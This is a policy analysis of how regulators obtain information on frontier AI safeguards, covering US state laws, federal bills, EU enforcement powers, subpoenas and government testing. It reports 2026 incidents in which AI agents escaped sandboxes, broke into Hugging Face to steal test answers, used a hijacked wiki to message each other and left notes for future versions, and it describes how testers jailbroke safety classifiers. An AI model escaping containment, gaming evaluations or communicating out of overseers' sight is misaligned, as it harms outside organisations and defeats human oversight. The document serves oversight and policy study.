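| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" mitigations | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
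| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### New York's demand for detail

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's approach differed markedly from California's on definitions, duties and penalties until the amendment of March 2026 brought the two into line. The Act now covers the same companies and the same narrow set of catastrophic risks as California's law, and the framework has the same ten subjects.

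For safety methods, the most important difference from SB 53 is that the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer handles each subject, including mitigations. A sentence such as "We apply safeguards in proportion to the risks we find" seems to satisfy SB 53 but would be hard to call detailed. The New York wording probably requires a developer to name its kinds of safeguards (level 2) and explain what leads it to use each one.

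Level 3 is less likely. The subject is "applying mitigations" after a risk assessment, so a company could write several pages about who meets, which test scores they look at and who signs off without explaining how it built a classifier. The Act's findings give some support to a stricter reading. In them, legislators complained that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

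Only the framework has to be detailed. The transparency report on each model has the same four summaries as California's, so readers may still be unable to tell which safeguards a particular model has.

Most large developers will presumably publish one framework for both states, in which case readers everywhere will benefit from New York's wording. OpenAI's current framework has two paragraphs on safety mitigations. If it still has two similar paragraphs in the spring of 2027, the phrase "in detail" will have had little effect.

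New York also gives its regulator more power to seek information. As in California, large developers must send summaries of their assessments of internally used models every three months, but in New York the regulator must agree to any different schedule. The regulator can make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. It could therefore seek more information about safeguards without a new statute.

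From 2028, the office must also send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report, which may include "any information" it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe in general terms how developers protect the models they use internally, as long as it reveals no trade secrets, but it isn't required to.

Large developers must also file a separate disclosure statement, but it covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safeguards. The amended Act has no audit or whistleblower clause, so New York will have few independent ways to check what developers write.

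### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as largely modelled on the California and New York laws. The act uses California's looser word, "approaches", so the framework itself should add nothing new about safeguards.

The Act also requires large developers to provide the four summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then use software to compare many reports at once. But the Act doesn't prescribe a common format, and two companies could label the same kind of test differently.

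From 2028, the Illinois Act requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its disclosure section. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

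The section under audit requires the company to follow its framework and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so checking compliance should mean checking whether what the company has written about its safeguards is true. Nobody outside the company can currently do this. In the dispute over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's recent releases, for example, the Midas Project could see only that OpenAI hadn't published them, whereas an auditor could find out whether OpenAI had ever assigned them.

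The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and forbidding them to copy anything or take notes. These rules protect secrets, but they may leave an auditor with little evidence to cite if the developer later disputes a finding.

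### What readers gain from an audit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to screen every biology question with a classifier, then switches it off for some business customers for three weeks. An auditor could discover this in the company's logs. If the auditor considers it a material deviation, the audit report must describe it, explain the reason and include any recommendations. The developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

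Readers would learn that the classifier exists, that an independent auditor had checked, and that it was off for three weeks, but not how the company built it. An audit can thus confirm a company's unsupported level 2 statement, but it won't normally raise the statement to level 3.

An audit may not show whether a company's safeguards work. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, but does not have to test the safeguards by attacking them. If a company promises to test its classifier before each release, the auditor checks that it did, but a promise of only "appropriate safeguards" leaves very little to check. Audits could strengthen the incentive to write vaguely, because any failure to keep a precise promise could appear in a published report. But an auditor who has to certify compliance has good reason to press the company to define its terms.

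The developer, not the auditor, redacts and publishes the report, under the same redaction rules as in California. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Even if they request the report, the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". But the Act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation.

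The value of the audits depends heavily on the quality of the auditors, whom the developers choose and pay. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares the auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the accounts they approve. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books, but fear for its reputation hadn't stopped Andersen from approving them.

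Accountants also have detailed standards to apply. Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Coalition notes that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one released in 2023 by NIST, the US standards agency.

Other states are working on this problem. According to the Coalition, California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from conducting audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Unlike the Illinois law, none of these measures requires developers to hire an auditor.

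Developers may have auditors before 2028 anyway. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Three proposals in Congress

The proposals of late 2026 are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who would examine the models, which largely determines what officials would learn about safeguards.

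The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, publicly or internally. State officials now learn about internally used models from summaries that the developers write. An evaluator might run the same test with and without a classifier, and ask the engineers how they trained it. This could give the government level 3 knowledge, along with evidence of the classifier's effect that doesn't depend on the company's own claims.

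The draft would also let CAISI, the federal centre that already tests some models by agreement, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model. To enforce such limits, officials would have to learn a good deal about how companies train their models. However, most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. A new liability provision might also make companies more guarded in public, because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and a published list of a safeguard's weaknesses could become evidence against them.

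Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, so officials would learn about safeguards partly from those organisations' reports. The developer would presumably have to explain which safeguards make its model safe enough, much as signatories of the EU code do in a Model Report. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had earlier called for independent monitors within AI companies who would evaluate risks, report them and "ensure transparency".

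Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on verification organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, a verifier may end up measuring each company against that company's own framework, and vague promises would then be as hard to check as they are for an auditor in Illinois. The original bill of July 2026 combined independent audits with risk-management frameworks, incident reports and model cards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Model cards are usually public, so that version would probably have given readers nationwide something like California's transparency report.

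How much the public would learn is the least certain part of all three proposals. Hashim and colleagues compare them by what the government could test and stop, and mention no duty to publish the findings. If the findings stayed confidential, the public would learn little beyond the outcome. For example, an approval under the MONITOR Act would show that the regulator considered a model acceptable, but not whether the reason was filtered data, refusal training or a classifier.

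### Whether federal law will override the states

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could still require their own documents in addition to whatever the federal government collects. This seemed much less likely a few months earlier.

President Trump had already tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules by executive order, arguing that 50 different regimes would hold back innovation and burden start-ups. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* doubted that the order would succeed, because states had been legislating on AI for years. Despite the order, SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and Illinois passed its law in the middle of the year.

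In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption of state law made it worse than nothing as written.

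The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would have overridden new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Those three subjects cover nearly everything useful for learning about safety methods. A single national standard could have made companies' disclosures easier to compare, but it would also have prevented state experiments with stronger disclosure rules, like those in New York and Illinois. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

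None of these federal bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill could still be vetoed by an administration that prefers light regulation.

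A federal law could still weaken the state channels without overriding them, because all three states let developers follow a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois allows it for the whole Act, provided that the federal law also requires independent third-party audits at least as strict as its own. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts might meet that condition, but the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators might not, because they aren't third-party auditors. In that case, Illinois would keep its published audit reports.

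## Incident reports, information requests and subpoenas

Frameworks, Model Reports and quarterly summaries reach officials at times the developer can plan for. Officials can also learn about safeguards when a developer has to report an incident, or when they use legal powers to demand records. Both happened in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Regulators then asked about safeguards in more detail than any published framework offers, but far more of the questions than the answers are public.

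### What an incident report has to contain

The EU and California both require developers to report their worst incidents, but they want to know very different things.

| | AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Every frontier developer, large or small |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which need actual harm |
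| First deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public |
| Contents | Chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response, then a root-cause analysis | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether it involved internal use |
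| Safeguards that failed | The root-cause analysis must cover them | No requirement |
| Follow-up | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | Optional amendments |

The root-cause analysis is the valuable part for anyone interested in safety methods. A signatory of the code has to explain what led the model to produce the harmful output, including any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. This requires naming the safeguard (level 2) and often describing it in more detail, since it is hard to explain why a classifier missed a request without saying what it was supposed to catch. The analysis also provides evidence of how well safeguards work, which developers rarely volunteer.

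A company that expects a lawsuit will want to write as little as possible. The European Commission has tried to reduce this worry by publishing a template for serious incident reports and making clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's incident report is closer to a notification. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes its purpose as letting the state track severe events and respond promptly, and a date and a short statement may be enough for that. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out the two deadlines, either of which a developer could meet without mentioning any safeguards.

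### The summer 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was public by the end of July.

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's public products and relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Nobody appears to have told them to do this. According to OpenAI, as quoted by DW, the models spent a substantial amount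 of computing power looking for a way out "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar failure at Anthropic, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's safeguards comes from OpenAI. According to a CNN story carried by KION, the company promised to give the authorities a technical report and then publish its findings. It released the report on 26 August. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the findings show OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that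 OpenAI had seen models escape in late May and let the evaluation continue.

Readers therefore know of three safeguards at level 2 (classifiers, a sandbox and monitoring) and have evidence that the sandbox and monitoring failed. The hack doesn't show whether the classifiers work, because they were off, or how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves with its normal protections. It does show how much OpenAI was relying on the sandbox.

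No law required OpenAI to publish any of this. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, written before the technical report came out, complains that almost everything outsiders knew about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Some information also came from Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion on its own, told law enforcement, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure covers the credentials Hugging Face revoked and the defences it added, but as the victim, Hugging Face could describe only its own side of the attack.

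### Why SB 53 did not cover the hack

State officials concluded that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Before the state took a position, Arnold and Llerena showed how the law's definition leads to that conclusion. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial loss was limited. The same three categories would exclude Anthropic's case unless the intrusions injured someone.

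The fourth category needs no injury, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents did bypass their restrictions and try to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
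2. **This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, and as far as anyone knew it had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
3. **The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with no injuries and modest losses is a long way from mass casualties.

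Their strongest criticism is that the definition is circular. A company or an official often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, without the facts a report is supposed to provide. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour, failed safeguards and signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, even if nobody has been harmed. Since the current reports are so short, requiring them in more cases would add little work for companies.

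Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the real mistake was the veto of SB 1047. But a California State Senate press release from his office may have raised expectations for SB 53 by giving "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. Under the current law, companies have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it fits the deception category.

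Even a wider trigger would have given officials little information about safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and how long that took, and whether the models were "helpful-only", that is, without the usual training to refuse. Several of these are level 3 questions, and a developer could leave all of them unanswered in a short plain statement. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition word for word, so their laws have the same gap. Ziosi and colleagues list getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

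### What OpenAI reported in Europe

The EU's rules had more effect. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack, although the office couldn't yet fine anyone for failing to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

Two smaller incidents show how much reporting depends on the company's own judgement of what is "serious". In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made this public in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident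 de sécurité* (in French) that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the reporting duty rather narrowly.

In the other incident, agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the AI Office. Euractiv reported that it had not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that it had. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have filed it late, which would reconcile the two accounts, but outsiders can't judge whether it reported "without undue delay" unless they know the date.

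None of these reports is public. But Regnier said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they intend to take, which suggests that the Commission will not accept a level 1 answer. The Commission was also talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques. Such conversations could reach level 3, but they leave even less of a public record than a filing does.

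### The powers in Articles 91 to 93

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to go beyond what companies choose to report. The Future of Life Institute's guide to enforcement explains them as a series of increasingly intrusive powers:

- **Article 91: information.** The Commission can demand the technical documentation, including the detailed description of safeguards that otherwise stays with the company, or any other information it needs.
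- **Article 92: evaluation.** If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access.
- **Article 93: measures.** The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

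Article 92 is potentially the most powerful provision for learning about safety methods. Officials with access to the model can test a classifier by attacking it, whereas a written answer can only describe it. Testing would give them evidence of how well the classifier works that doesn't depend on the provider's own tests.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Grounds for a fine include breaking the substantive rules, refusing access to a model, and failing to comply with a request under Article 93. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that failing to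 answer an information request is enough by itself for a fine. The Commission can also fine a company for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, companies that build on a model can complain about the provider, and the Act's scientific panel can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

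### The first requests

The AI Office started with formal requests under Article 91. Mätzler dates the first ones to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in two speeches in October. They went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which she did not name. She said the requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The security questions look like a direct response to the summer's escapes.

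OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates these requests to October, so they may have been separate from the August requests.

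By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and what lay behind reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The third question is the most useful for tracing safety methods. A full answer would list the safeguards before and after the changes and give a reason for each change, which no current law requires any company to publish. The last question concerns a weakness that OpenAI had acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card, so officials were following up something a reader of public documents could also have found.

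Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would probably reveal at least which duties the Commission suspects the companies of breaking. So far the public knows what the questions are about but has seen none of the replies.

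### The dispute over research

The companies may have a defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* interprets this as putting the hack outside the Act, since OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally and the duty to report incidents applies to providers of models already on the market.

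That reading leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. The European Digital SME Alliance notes that this model was a released product, available in Europe, and that its provider has duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. OpenAI evidently thought it wise to report the hack, whatever it believes about the exemption. An incident that involves only unreleased models is a harder case. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model the company never releases may fall under the Act.

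The Commission also seems able to argue that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a possibility that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. Article 55 gives this some support because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would seem to add nothing if everything before release were exempt. Still, the duty applies to providers of models on the market, and a court may agree with the legal experts who questioned the Act's reach in October.

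The outcome will determine how much officials can learn about models in testing, when safeguards are often weakest. If the exemption covers testing, the AI Office could demand a full account of the safeguards on a public chatbot but not of the sandbox containing its more capable successor.

### Subpoenas in the United States

American officials have relied mostly on older consumer-protection powers. With a subpoena, which is an order to hand over documents or testify, they can demand the actual records, whereas SB 53 lets a company write its own summary.

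The Alabama Attorney General published the subpoena he served on OpenAI in August, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). It makes 16 requests under the state's deceptive trade practices law. OpenAI must "describe in detail all safety measures" it applied in the testing that led to the hack, and produce every document relating to them. It must also produce any policy meant to keep its evaluations safe, along with material about concerns that such policies were missing. Other requests cover employees who raised concerns about testing, and cases in which a model left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself. The instructions extend the requests to drafts and earlier versions of documents.

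A full response would reach level 3 and include internal doubts that no company would put in a system card. But it would cover only the safeguards around OpenAI's tests, and would reveal little about how OpenAI trains its public models to refuse dangerous requests.

Other states have acted in groups. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states in June, before the hack. After the hack, 15 states demanded information from the company. Officials' public statements about safeguards are not always more reliable than the company's own. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but OpenAI says the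 model was still in internal testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider look at incidents involving OpenAI's models. Cheng (2026) reports in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* that Bonta called the matter "a top priority" and was also examining Anthropic.

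About seven weeks after the subpoena, the state sued OpenAI. The complaint's allegations about missing safeguards during training and experiments are more specific than anything SB 53 has so far made public about OpenAI's internal use of its models. They are only allegations, and OpenAI had already acknowledged turning off classifiers for the test in July. But complaints are normally public, so a lawsuit can reveal information that would otherwise stay in an investigator's files.

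The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it has reason to compare what a company told customers about a safeguard with what its engineers built. The public has learned which subjects interest the agency, but nothing new about the safeguards.

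### California's anonymised annual report

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents. The incident reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, so the yearly report may be the only official account of these incidents that most people ever see.

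OES's summary is unlikely to contain much about safety methods. OES must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Aggregation works badly when there are only a handful of incidents at a few famous companies. If OES reviewed two incidents in a year and described the safeguard that failed in each, many readers could guess which companies were involved, so it may have to say very little. Developers also don't have to mention safeguards in their reports, so OES may not have those details to summarise.

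The first edition could even omit the hack of Hugging Face, because the state has concluded that the hack didn't meet the threshold. Members of the public, including victims and researchers, can also report incidents to OES, but OES doesn't have to review those reports and would apply the same definition if it did.

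## Government testing before release

Officials obtain documents about a safeguard through information requests and subpoenas, while government testers can try to break the safeguard itself. The main testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the best-documented case, a developer gave both the design details of its classifiers, which no published framework contains. But most of this access depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer can withhold a model, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1 in 2026.

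### Who has agreed to what

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies these as the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was urging it to submit its models.

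The published terms are brief. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with each company on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to ANSI (2024), the American standards body. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, NIST announced at the time. The 2026 announcement adds testing in classified environments and evaluators from other agencies. It mentions no duty to submit every model, no minimum testing time and no duty to repair a safeguard that fails, and NIST expects only "voluntary product improvements".

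Even less is public about the British arrangements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI and the kinds of access the institute has received, but not what either company has promised for future models.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model whether or not the developer consents. But so far the Commission has only sent developers written questions.

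### The White House framework

President Trump created a second American route to government testing before release in June 2026. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

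This framework will probably reveal little about safety methods, even to officials. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of how well they carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure how dangerous a model could be, not how well its safeguards contain that danger. The order also places nondisclosure requirements on access.

Agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both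 set the threshold and judge which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors.

The White House now also has closer ties to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If political officials can influence which results the centre publishes, readers have less reason to be reassured when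 it publishes nothing about a model.

### One test, step by step

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a government test works. The two institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Anthropic gave the testers much more than a finished chatbot:

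| What testers received | How it helps them | What the public learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of the classifiers | They can find weaknesses before launch | The classifiers' name and purpose |
| Models with no safeguards, some safeguards and all of them | They can see what each safeguard adds | That these versions exist |
| Details of the safeguards' design, and known weaknesses | They can aim at the likeliest gaps | That Anthropic shared them |
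| The detailed content policy | They can check exactly what the classifiers should block | That it lists specific prohibited requests |
| The classifiers' scores as the test runs | They can see how close an attack came to working | That testers saw the scores |

The testers could first develop an attack against an unprotected model, then adapt it to get past one safeguard after another. When they found a weakness, they told Anthropic, which changed the classifiers and let them try again. At critical points the two sides communicated daily. The testers also commented on Anthropic's plans for monitoring its models after release, how quickly it could respond to problems, and where it needed more evidence for its assumptions about threats.

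According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is appropriate for measuring a model's knowledge of weapons, since refusals would hide it. But testing only these versions provides no evidence about the public versions' safeguards, so CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 doesn't show how often it has tested safeguards.

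NIST's announcement also doesn't specify who decides what to publish, and gives no results from the 40 evaluations. In December 2024, the two institutes published their own findings from a joint test of OpenAI's o1, with an overview in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and a longer technical report. But when they tested safeguards the following year, the companies published the details and the institutes referred readers to them. This arrangement protects information that could help attackers, but it lets the company choose which of its weaknesses to describe.

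### Why testers can learn more than a filing tells

A refusal doesn't show which safeguard produced it, but testers who can switch safeguards on and off can find out. Suppose they send the same 200 dangerous requests to four versions of a model (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 190 |
| Refusal training only | 40 |
| Classifier only | 19 |
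| Both | 15 |

Of the 190 requests that the unprotected model would answer, refusal training stops 150 (79%) and the classifier stops 171 (90%). If the two failed independently, only about four requests would get past both (190 × 40/190 × 19/190). But 15 do, because the classifier tends to miss the same requests as refusal training. Using both therefore blocks only four more requests than using the classifier alone.

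A Model Report under the EU code has to compare the model's full abilities with its risks when safeguards are in place. In this example, the report could satisfy that requirement with only the first and last rows, 190 and 15. The safeguards would look strong together, but officials wouldn't know that one safeguard was nearly redundant.

Testers also benefit from seeing the classifier's scores, because they learn very little from a failed attempt if they see only that the classifier blocked the request. If the score falls from 0.97 to 0.71 after they change the wording, they know the change helped, even though the request was still blocked. With the scores, they can find in days a weakness that might otherwise take much longer to find.

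Knowing a safeguard's design also helps testers look for weaknesses more efficiently. They need different tests for a classifier that examines each message separately than for one that examines the whole conversation. Testers who don't know which kind they face may spend most of their time on attacks that can't work, and then report that the safeguard is strong.

To test a safeguard well, testers need to know how it works, which is level 3 on the scale of detail. This access also affects how to interpret their results. If testers who have a classifier's scores and design documents can't break it, that is strong evidence that it works. If they do break it, the danger to the public may be smaller than it sounds, because most attackers have neither. A determined attacker probably knows less than these testers but more than most attackers, since people can learn a lot about a public system by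 trying thousands of requests.

### What the 2025 accounts revealed

Anthropic named the safeguard that the institutes tested (level 2) and admitted that early versions had serious weaknesses. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. They also built an automated system that improved attacks step by step, and used it to produce a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests.

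Anthropic said it had patched some of these weaknesses. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only one version of the attack. This is useful evidence that the testing changed the product, and a reader of a later system card would know that the classifiers had changed since their first versions. But Anthropic didn't explain how the new structure works.

Anthropic also gave no numbers, so readers can't tell how many attempts the testers made, how long each weakness took to find, or how the rebuilt classifiers did against the same attacks. Without those figures, its account is better evidence that the testers were skilled than that the safeguards are now strong. Anthropic did disclose that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, so some of the weaknesses were in products people were already using.

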